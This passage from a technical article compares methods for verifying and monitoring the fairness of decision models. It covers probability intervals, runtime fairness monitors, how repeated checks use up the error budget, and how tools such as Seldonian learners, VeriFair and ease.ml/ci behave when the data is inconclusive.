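The paper also shows how bounding each probability separately loses information. A chain can move to only one next state at a time, so the probabilities of two different moves from the same state add up to at most 1. But the published algorithm computes the range of the sum by interval arithmetic, which gives 0 to 2. Using the true range, 0 to 1, would cut the error in half.

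For products of small probabilities, separate intervals can be much tighter. Suppose two independent rates are both 0.1, with 1,000 records each. Multiplying their intervals gives an upper bound 0.012 above the estimate of 0.01. The single statistic uses products of 0s and 1s, which still range from 0 to 1, so its error is 0.043. For two equal rates and this much data, the single statistic is better only if the rates are above about 0.43. The expression for equal opportunity contains such products, so the better method for it depends on the rates.

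In simulations of a bank and a college, the monitor took less than a millisecond per update. Henzinger and colleagues also built a Bayesian version, which starts from a prior belief about the probabilities. Its intervals narrowed faster when that belief was accurate, but often missed the true value when it was poor.

A follow-up, *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (2025), also covers chains whose states the monitor can only partially observe. That version has a more expressive language but a slower algorithm. *FairMon* (2026) presents a monitoring tool for high-stakes decisions such as lending and hiring. It extends RTLola, a language for describing monitors of data streams, with operators for conditional probabilities, so users can write fairness definitions concisely.

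### What repeated checks cost

A safety test uses a fixed data set once, but the other tools check repeatedly, and each check is another chance to be wrong. Renggli and colleagues work out how much of δ each check can use. If the developer sees no results, each of *H* checks gets δ/*H*. If the developer sees every pass or fail, they can base the next model on those results. Up to 2^*H* sequences of results are possible, and each can lead to a different model, so each check gets δ/2^*H*. If the team replaces the test set after the first pass, every earlier check on the current set must have failed, so each check can get δ/*H* again.

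This last case describes a learner that tries again after No Solution Found. UMass requires new safety data for each attempt, but a bank could plan for up to ten attempts on the same data and test each at δ/10. Its bound on the gap would rise from 0.154 to 0.176, still below 0.2. The guarantee holds only if the next attempt uses nothing from the safety data except the fact that the last one failed. The Seldonian Engine can also report the upper bounds, and an analyst who used them to adjust the next attempt would invalidate the guarantee.

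The table gives the half-width of the interval for one rate with 1,000 people and a share of 0.025.

| Checks | Half-width |
|---|---|
| One | 0.047 |
| Up to ten, ending at the first pass | 0.058 |
| Ten, with every result visible | 0.075 |
| After every person, with VeriFair's inequality | 0.080 |
| After every person, with shares proportional to 1/n² | 0.097 |

Henzinger and colleagues guarantee that at any chosen moment, the interval is wrong with probability at most δ. They don't divide δ over time, so the probability that the interval is wrong at some point during a long run is higher, and it approaches 1 for an endless run. Someone who raises an alarm the first time the interval excludes the limit will therefore have more false alarms than δ suggests.

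### When the data can't decide

The tools also differ in what they do when the interval contains the limit. Hoeffding intervals from the bank's data on 1,000 people of each sex can neither confirm nor rule out a violation of the 80% rule. A Seldonian learner would refuse to return the model. VeriFair would generate more people. The monitor of Albarghouthi and Vinitsky would report nothing, and the classifier would stay in use. Henzinger and colleagues' monitor would output the interval and leave the decision to the user.

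In ease.ml/ci, the user chooses what happens when the result is unknown. The `fp-free` mode rejects the model, as a safety test does. The `fn-free` mode accepts it, so a model that meets the condition almost always passes, but a model that falls short by up to twice the tolerance can also pass. Renggli and colleagues suggest `fn-free` for catching models of unacceptably low quality and `fp-free` for ensuring that accuracy improves.

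A monitor that reports only proven violations can take a long time to report one. In the recession example, the gap grew to 0.22, just over the limit of 0.2. Proving the violation in a single check would take about 22,000 people of each sex with separate Hoeffding intervals, or about 67,000 with VeriFair's inequality. All of them would have to apply after the change, since older decisions would pull the estimated gap back toward 0.06. Albarghouthi and Vinitsky suggest discarding old decisions as new ones arrive, but a window short enough to follow the change might never include enough people to prove the violation.
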